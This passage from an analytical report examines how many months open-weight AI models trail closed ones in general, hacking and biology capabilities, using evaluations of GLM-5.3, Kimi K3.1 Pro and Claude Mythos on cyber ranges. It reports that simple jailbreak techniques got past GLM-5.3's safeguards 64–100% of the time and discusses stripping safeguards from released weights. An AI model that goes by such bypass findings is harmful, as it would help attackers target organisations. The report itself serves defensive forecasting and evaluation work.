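Frontier progress may also have sped up since. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models scored 169 on the ECI in late October 2026. That is a rise of about 18 points a year from GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 in October 2025, or about 16 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1 that December. Two endpoints give only a crude estimate of the rate, especially as Epoch AI revises old scores when it adds new results. But if the rate is 16 to 18 points a year, an 8-point gap now corresponds to five to six months. Faster progress can therefore leave defenders with less time even if open-weight models stay the same number of points behind.

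### Estimates of the general lag

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind in late 2024, three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. It used a different method each time, so the differences between these estimates may not reflect real changes in the delay.

In 2024 Epoch AI compared models on individual benchmarks and found lags of 5 to 22 months. In October 2025 it switched to the ECI and averaged the lag across the range of scores that both open-weight and closed models had reached since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. This method treated near-ties as matches, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 despite scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. In May 2026 Epoch AI averaged over days instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it calculated how long ago the frontier had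 been at the level of the best open-weight model.

The October and 2024 estimates cover periods that overlap by nearly two years, so much of the apparent fall from a year to three months must come from the change of method. The rise from three months to four is well within the October estimate's margin of error. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data and covered models released up to October 2025, put the gap at four to eight months and said it had narrowed over two years.

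*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score to the release of the open-weight model's weights. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, which became the best American open-weight model on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind.

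An open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 by 3 December. This makes an average over days, like Epoch AI's in May, higher than an average over release dates. For example, if a model is 64 days behind at release and stays the best open-weight model for 100 days, its average lag over that time is about 114 days.

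A model's measured lag also depends on the index used. On Epoch AI's current ECI scores, Llama 3.1 405B was only 33 days behind, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first closed model to reach its score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released five weeks before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored less than 0.2 points below Llama. If it had scored slightly higher, the lag would have been 71 days, the same as Raschka's figure. In October 2025, Epoch AI rated Llama level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama came out, which would mean there was no lag. DeepSeek-R1 was 34 days behind on the ECI and 130 on Raschka's count, while Kimi K3 was 133 days behind on the ECI and 95 on Raschka's count. A change of a month or two in one model's lag is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers are speeding up or slowing down.

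### How long defenders have had to wait

All these calculations start from an open-weight model and look back to when a closed model reached the same level. Defenders usually want to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match an alarming closed model that has just been released. This wait tends to be longer, because an open-weight model that scores slightly below the closed one doesn't end it, even though that open-weight model's own lag may be short.

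The table uses Epoch AI's scores for closed models that set a new record between September 2024 and February 2026.

| Closed-weight model | Released | First open-weight model to match its ECI score | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 116 |
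| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 286 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 243 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 182 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 240 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 217 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 161 |

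The median delay is about seven months, with a range from under four months to over nine. Defenders who counted on seven months would have been late about half the time. Those who finished preparing within 115 days would have been ready for all ten models, at least by this measure of general ability.

These ten cases are not independent, because one release can end several waits at once, as Kimi K3 did with three. K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and raised the best open-weight score from 152.0 to 157.3. At their average rate of progress, the best closed models take about four and a half months to gain that much. The dates for K3 are slightly too early for anyone who wanted a private copy, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights only at the end of July.

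The table also leaves out unfinished waits. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, and five months later no open-weight model on the index had matched its score of 158.6. Leaving out such cases makes the typical wait look shorter than it is, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished.

### The lag in hacking ability

Kimi K3's general scores overstated its hacking ability, so the figures that matter most to security teams come from tests of hacking itself.

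AISI published a detailed comparison in July 2026, before it had fully tested K3. It used 70 short tasks from its full set of 96 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its source code. AISI considers 18 of them suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 call for roughly one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

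GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the most capable closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it later used for K3. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a specific hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Fixing a missing skill would probably take training on security tasks, but better supporting software might help the model keep a long plan going, and users could add that software without waiting for a new model.

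On the network test, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was already below the frontier, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months. AISI's overall range of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model on each type of test. That is the right choice for a warning, because an attacker can also pick the best model. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few test networks. These networks also have no active defenders, so a model that gets far in one might fail against a well-protected company.

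The lag had been longer, at 6 to 10 months, in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It shortened even though closed frontier models were improving quickly up to February 2026. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would also make the much larger jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open-weight models had stayed on the old trend, six months behind, they would have taken about 13 months to match it. They seem to have improved faster than that, since in December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

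The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, someone could give V4-Pro dozens of attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI gave each model the same number of attempts, so the lag it measured does not reflect this advantage.

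Three months later, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). They used a version of the ECI that Epoch AI had built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure a model's ability to construct exploits. Mantell and Stewart give the scores behind the estimate. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, which is between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

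AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and measured the lag differently, so AISI's 4 to 7 months and Epoch AI's 6 to 7 are not evidence that it was growing. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October, by which time GLM-5.3 was already out.

A third estimate is close to both. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 cyber tasks and found open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus measured ability by the length of task a model can complete, in human working time, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals the doubling time, the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

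### Biology

Published evidence on the lag in biology is thin. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first outscored biologists with doctorates on a set of open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024, and that by 2025 the best model's score was 60% above theirs. In another AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher for those who used frontier models than for those who had only the internet. These results show when an ability first appeared in a leading model, but not when it first appeared in one that anyone can download.

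OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss give a rough estimate of the lag for one model. The modified version of gpt-oss was about level with o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, and OpenAI released gpt-oss 111 days after o3. That suggests a lag of just under four months, or somewhat longer by OpenAI's own tests. This is a single case in which one company made both models, so it is weak evidence of how long a developer without OpenAI's methods and data would need.

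Governments may have little time to prepare tests for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and could not rule out that it would help people make biological weapons. Sixty-four days later, Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking, an open-weight model that scored higher on the ECI, though it was not necessarily better at biology. Governments that wanted to test whether the Qwen model could help people make biological weapons had about nine weeks to prepare before its release.

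### What can make the lag look shorter or longer than it is

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. It suspects that developers who publish weights tune their models more aggressively to do well on public benchmarks. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

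The lag measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have raised its scores. But the lag on real work could be longer than on any benchmark, because the largest closed developers have more business customers and learn from their feedback.

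Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes open-weight models look further behind than they are. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. With task length doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than the lag Lyptus measured between open and closed models. The comparison is still fair if evaluators give both kinds of model the same token limit and both benefit equally from more tokens. But an attacker running a cheap open-weight model may allow it far more tokens than an evaluator would. AISI elicited open-weight models lightly, which probably makes its lags slightly too long.

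Epoch AI and Raschka can understate the lag because they can count only models that outsiders can test, and companies sometimes keep their best models private for months. If a company trained a model with a dangerous skill in January and released it in April, and an open-weight model matched it in August, the published lag would be four months, although the skill had existed for seven.

An average also hides differences between skills and between countries. Epoch AI found open-weight models about 7 months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It also compared all Chinese models, open and closed, with American ones. The Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, but the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. A defender who relied on that average would sometimes have had only 4 months instead of 7.

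### From published weights to a gaming computer

A lag ends when someone publishes the weights, but Lambert pointed out that the largest models are expensive to run, so someone working alone at home has to wait until a much smaller model matches them.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated this longer delay for models with up to 40 billion weights, which can run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card then priced at under $2,500. These models matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier on four measures. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

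The ECI gives a similar or slightly longer delay for 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B came out two days less than a year after o3, the first closed model to reach its score. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month, came out more than 15 months after the first closed model to match it. Two models are too few to show that the delay is growing, but neither supports an estimate as short as six months.

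The four measures in the 2025 study were two sets of exam-style questions, a combined index, and a ranking based on people's preferences between answers. None tested long hacking tasks. Running an attack with thousands of steps takes far more computing than answering a question, and a home computer may be too slow to finish it in a useful time even if the model has the skill. A novice seeking biology advice needs only a modest number of good answers. The spread of models to home computers could therefore matter sooner for biology than for cyberattacks, provided small models retain enough specialist knowledge.

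People who rent computing power benefit from falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 when a frontier model can first do it would cost $100 to $200 a year later and $10 to $40 after two years. An attack that is worth $1,000 only against a valuable target might be worth trying against thousands of small businesses at $10 to $40 each.

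Safeguards add to the delay only until someone removes them and shares the modified model. Casper's count of some 7,000 models without safeguards and the download figures for gpt-oss-120b are only a rough guide to how widely models spread. One automated system may download the same model many times, and a single download can supply a whole organisation. Many of the models Casper counted may also be near-copies of one another.

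For early warning, it would be more useful to know how soon after each major open-weight release someone posts a capable copy with the safeguards removed, and how well that copy scores on dangerous tasks. If an open-weight model arrives seven months after the closed model it matches, and a copy without safeguards is posted three days later, the safeguards have added three days to the seven months defenders had to prepare.

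## Two tests of foresight in 2026: GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Past lags between closed-weight and open-weight models are useful to defenders only if they help predict the next lag. Two open-weight releases in 2026 offer a test, because several people had predicted whether or when open-weight models would match a particular jump in hacking ability. Closed-weight models made that jump in April. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came close to that level in August on tests of building exploits, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached it in the autumn on tests of attacking whole networks.

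### What people expected after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from commercial release and offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). AISI tested the model on its 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

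Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later explained the limited release in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing that the pace of AI progress had suggested to the company that many other models would eventually gain the same ability. They wrote this in September, when it had already started to happen, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed in April. The company's actions in April are better evidence. Epoch AI puts the cost of the defensive programme at more than $100 million, and spending that much on a head start would have made little sense if Anthropic had expected nobody to catch up. Glasswing's members used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But "eventually" was too vague to help a hospital decide whether to replace its old servers this year or next.

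Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the network attack, in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not confined to one family of models. Because Anthropic and OpenAI both made the jump in the same month, it was much less likely to depend on a secret that others would take years to find.

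In April, Lambert forecast a wait of 6 to 18 months. In July, AISI forecast a lag of 4 to 7 months but warned that the estimate might not hold for this jump.

Other evidence suggested which developer might reach that point first. In CAISI's July tests, as in AISI's short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported that GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models in security evaluations by two firms, Graphistry and Semgrep.

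### Where GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models share the same base and every gain came from post-training. Z.AI adds that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training increased.

The table gives some of Z.AI's published scores. The last column shows the best American model in Z.AI's comparison, which is not the same model on every test.

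| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Get from a browser flaw towards taking control | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Build working exploits (869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same tasks with more time | 39 | 130 | 293 |
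| DeepSWE | Programming | 46.2% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Long tasks at a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

GLM-5.3 scored seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on CyberGym, which suggested that Z.AI had caught up with the American developers. On ExploitBench its score more than doubled but was still almost 24 points behind theirs. CyberGym was poorly suited to detecting this jump because GLM-5.2 already scored highly on it. Its scores also give defenders little indication of how many new flaws a model will find. When CyberGym's creators looked for unknown flaws, they recorded 759 crashes, from which manual checks confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

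The ExploitGym results are also relevant to elicitation. Tripling the time allowed raised GLM-5.3's count by about a quarter and the best American model's by more than a third. So at least on this test, giving both models more time would not have closed the gap.

It is unclear how far Z.AI set out to create this ability. KrASIA quotes the company describing GLM-5.3 as having "emergent cyber capabilities", which suggests a by-product of training it to program. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained the model for cyber tasks. Both can be partly true. A model that learns to manage long programming tasks will probably also abandon fewer exploits halfway, and the large rise on Terminal Bench 3.0 fits that. Training on hacking tasks would then add to this effect. Z.AI could separate the two effects by repeating the post-training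 without the hacking tasks. This would be expensive, but it would show other developers whether to expect the same surprise.

The unchanged base model matters more for people outside Z.AI. Evaluators who tested GLM-5.2 as shipped, after Z.AI published its weights on 16 June, would have recorded 24.4% on ExploitBench. Within two months, Z.AI had reached 54.4% with the same base. Z.AI presumably had far more skill, data and computing power than most attackers. But in the worst-case terms used earlier, the highest score that someone with a similar budget could get from the June release was at least about 54%, although starting from the published version rather than the base might change that figure somewhat. A count of large pre-training runs would not have shown this improvement.

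### What happened during the two-week hold

Z.AI did not publish the weights when it announced the model. In a statement that traeai reproduces, it said it would wait two weeks, until about 28 August, while "selected security partners" tested the model in controlled settings. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the weights.

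Z.AI had been using GLM-5.3 to look for software flaws before the announcement. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists its partners in these trials as Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that 1,097 were of medium to high severity and some were about 40 years old.

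Finding these flaws protects users only once the software's maintainers fix them and users install the fixes. If maintainers had first heard of all 2,436 flaws on 14 August, they would have had to fix 174 a day to finish before the weights came out, though some had probably heard earlier. Even so, the people who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August could search the same projects with the same model.

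Z.AI's two-week hold on the GLM-5.3 weights was only three days longer than the one Moonshot had planned for Kimi K3. Moonshot launched that model on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, without presenting the delay as a safety measure. Z.AI, by contrast, explained why it was waiting and gave outside testers work to do. Its announcement also gave defenders two weeks' notice of almost exactly when a dangerous ability would become public, which is rare. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI then published the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on their use.

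### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about 20 days after the weights were due. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Their own assessment for Anthropic followed on 29 September. They wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build a complete exploit without human help. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

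Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.AI's safeguards therefore can't have delayed misuse by much, even among people who don't know how to retrain a model.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had reasons to like both findings. If GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos Preview, Anthropic's caution in April looks wise, and the safeguard results make Claude look like the responsible choice. Organisations with less at stake found similar progress, though none repeated Anthropic's comparison. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had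 seen from an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These results support a slightly weaker claim than "GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview". GLM-5.3 scored just below GPT-5.5 on the cyber index that Lee and Barry used, and it had roughly caught up with April's models at building exploits. Given Irregular's results, it is less certain that GLM-5.3 could also carry an attack through a whole network as well as those models did.

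### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the filtered data

In July, UK AISI and CAISI published results showing that Kimi K3 was poor at building exploits, so few people would have expected Moonshot to be the next developer to reach this level.

Three months later Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro and promised the weights by 4 November. In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas of work. So this was another large gain without a new base model. Moonshot also claims that each addition of computing power to post-training brings "stable, predictable returns". If that is true for hacking too, the company could have estimated K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before training finished. Z.AI's experience in August suggests that developers should not count on hacking ability being this predictable.

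Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by filtering cyber data. It reported that the filtered model scored 81.0% on an internal test and an unfiltered build scored 90.5%. Since Moonshot has not published the test, outsiders can't tell whether it covers the skills that matter most to attackers. The unfiltered build's high score suggests that many of the tasks were easy for a model of this kind, so the difference could be larger on harder tasks.

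Taken at face value, the filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Suppose the score is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Running the filtered model twice on each task would then solve 1 − 0.19², or about 96%, compared with 90.5% for one attempt by the unfiltered model. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge will fail the same task repeatedly. Still, if a model is cheap to run, attackers may be able to make up for a reduction of this size by trying again.

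If Moonshot applied the filter only to the new stage of training, it would not have removed anything K3 had already learned, because K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights. The filtering experiments that worked best, such as *Deep Ignorance*, removed the material before the model had seen any of it.

### AISI's tests in December

On 8 December AISI reported that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new cyber ranges. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level on these ranges. Faisal (2026) describes the ranges in some detail in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

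The first, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside it and must complete a 23-step attack. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website. The machines behind the website have the latest security updates. Zero Energy is the hardest. AISI planted no route through it, and a security review had found no way in.

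| Range | Attempts by each model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 10 | 3 successes; step 20 on average | 2 successes; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 10 | 1 success | None; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 12 | None | None |

K3.1 Pro finished slightly ahead, but a difference of one success in ten attempts is almost no evidence of which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI therefore claims only that the two models are comparable, and accepts that there may be modest differences it could not detect.

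AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplies it to customers. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Moonshot's filtering did not stop it from matching Mythos 5, a closed model without that filtering, in attacks on these networks. AISI also did not try to retrain K3.1 Pro for hacking, so the result is a lower bound on what a skilled group could get from the weights.

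Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 at Moonshot's prices. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker also pays for failed attempts. If those cost the same, one success costs about $140 on average on Doing Life and about $420 on the advanced version. Failed attempts may well cost more, since a stuck model can keep going until it reaches the limit of 200 million tokens.

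The networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and AISI had planted a route through both versions of Doing Life. None of the networks included cloud services, which most companies now depend on. AISI says the results do not necessarily mean that either model could compromise a well-defended network.

This time AISI did not test exploit development, K3's main weakness in July. K3.1 Pro might therefore match Mythos 5 at moving through a network but still be well behind it at turning a newly found flaw into an attack.

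### How the forecasts compare with the dates

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would end between 7 August and 7 November. GLM-5.3's weights were due about 28 August, 143 days after the announcement, and K3.1 Pro's were due by 4 November, 211 days after it. Both dates fall within that range.

AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, so K3.1 Pro's date needs a small adjustment. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so a model that matches Mythos 5 has probably matched Mythos Preview too. Measured from Mythos 5, the lag was about four and a half months to K3.1 Pro's launch in October, and nearly five months to the release of its weights.

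Other forecasts did less well. The table applies each of them to the announcement of Mythos Preview.

| Basis of the forecast | Period it gives for an open-weight match | GLM-5.3 (about 28 August) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (by 4 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's lag from July 2026, 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 | Within the period | Within the period |
| AISI's lag for models of January to September 2025, 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 | 40 days early | Within the period |
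| Lambert's guess, 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | 40 days early | Within the period |
| Open-weight models stay on their old trend, about 13 months | May 2027 | 8 months early | 6 months early |

The last row is the most instructive failure. Mythos Preview was so far above the earlier trend that extending the line through past open-weight scores would have predicted a long wait before an open-weight model matched it. Instead, open-weight developers made a jump of their own. In this case, starting from what closed models could already do and adding the usual lag worked much better than extrapolating from past open-weight scores.

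AISI deserves only part of the credit. It published the lag in July, when three of the seven months had already passed, and it expressly declined to promise that the figure would hold for this jump. The period implied by the lag is also three months wide, and how well GLM-5.3 fits it depends on whether near-equality in exploit building counts as a match. On AISI's network tests, the first match came with K3.1 Pro, at the end of the period. Two successes of this kind make the lag a reasonable planning assumption but do not show that it will hold for the next jump.

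Anthropic was right that the ability would spread, and its limited release gave Glasswing's members 143 days with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Other defenders had the same 143 days' warning that an AI could build exploits, and AISI's results showed that it could cross a simple network, but they could not use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

The forecasts of harm are harder to judge. Anthropic had feared that the spread of this ability would make serious cyberattacks much easier. According to Blanco, Lambert replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is a short time, victims do not always disclose attacks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Lambert was less confident by the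 end of October.

### Where the surprise lay

The jump by closed models in April surprised people who had been following the numbers closely. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster of AISI's two trend estimates. Knowing the lag would not have helped people predict the jump, because before April nobody outside the companies had seen the ability in a closed model.

Open-weight models followed at about the time AISI had estimated in July.

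It was also unsurprising that Z.AI got there first. It had published the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, and its GLM-5.1 had already done well in Lebovic's tests in April. But the speed was surprising. Lambert called the rise in GLM-5.3's scores "somewhat astounding", and Z.AI had not expected it either, although it had the training records, the earlier versions and the staff who built them. An outsider who knew only the public lag could have predicted the date better than Z.AI predicted its own model's ability. However, it is easier to predict that one of several companies will reach a level within three months than to predict how a particular training run will turn out.

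Moonshot's progress was the bigger surprise. In July, K3 was well behind the leading American models on the older range, but by December its successor, K3.1 Pro, was level with a leading American model from June. A forecaster who had taken K3's poor results as a sign of how Moonshot trained its models would have expected it to stay behind for longer. AISI used different networks in December, so the two sets of results do not measure the improvement exactly.

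Anyone who wants to test a model before its release, or persuade its developer to wait, has to know which developer to approach, but a company defending its network hardly needs to know who will publish the weights. For both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, each developer needed only more post-training on a base model it already had. Such training can happen within two or three months and leaves outsiders little to observe.

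### The forecast for 2027

Martin reports that AISI has cited a newer forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models are likely to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. This forecast improves on Anthropic's by including a date, though a whole year is a wide range. If "today" means December 2026, AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag gives a narrower range of April to July 2027.

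The Zero Energy range can be used to test whether the lag holds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models compromised it in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra was out by late October 2026, when Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with it in the launch post. If the lag holds, an open-weight model should be able to match that result by the end of May 2027. K3.1 Pro's twelve failures on Zero Energy are still somewhat reassuring for a defender whose network has no known weaknesses, but perhaps only for another six months.

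## Does access to weights help outsiders forecast capabilities?

The lag AISI calculated gave the best forecast of when open-weight models would catch up in 2026. AISI based it on test scores, which it got by running the open-weight models through hosting companies. Outsiders could also try to anticipate dangerous capabilities by fitting trends to dozens of public models, training a weak model until it does what a stronger one will later do without that training, testing a released model against real targets, or studying its internal calculations. Some of this work improves foresight, but less of it depends on holding the weights than advocates of open release imply.

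### Forecasting from many public models

A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more training compute. Particular skills, such as arithmetic, are harder to predict, and some seem to appear suddenly. A developer can study a skill by training the same design at several sizes, but few outsiders can afford to do this. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used benchmark scores from 77 open models that other people had already trained. The models came from 21 families, each a single design trained at several sizes.

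Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the weighted averages of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. One average, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the differences. Two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

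Write S for general ability, C for training compute and p for the share of some harder set of tasks that a model solves. In simplified form, the method assumes that

S = a log C + b

log(p / (1 − p)) = cS + d.

The values of a and b differ between model families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The values of c and d are the same for every family, so a researcher can estimate them from any mixture of models.

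Suppose c is 2 and d is −5. Models with S equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4 would solve about 5%, 27%, 73% and 95% of the tasks. Someone who had tested only the models at 1 and 4 would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Testing a few dozen models in between would show the curve, and its lower end may be enough to estimate the rest.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. Their predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone, on tasks that researchers had described as emerging suddenly, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent benchmarks. They registered their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the new models also fitted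 the curves.

The method can predict the performance of a model with secret weights, such as GPT-4, from its benchmark scores alone. But most of the data behind the method came from open models. Their developers had released versions without post-training, which made model families easier to compare, and had disclosed enough about model size and training data for outsiders to estimate training compute.

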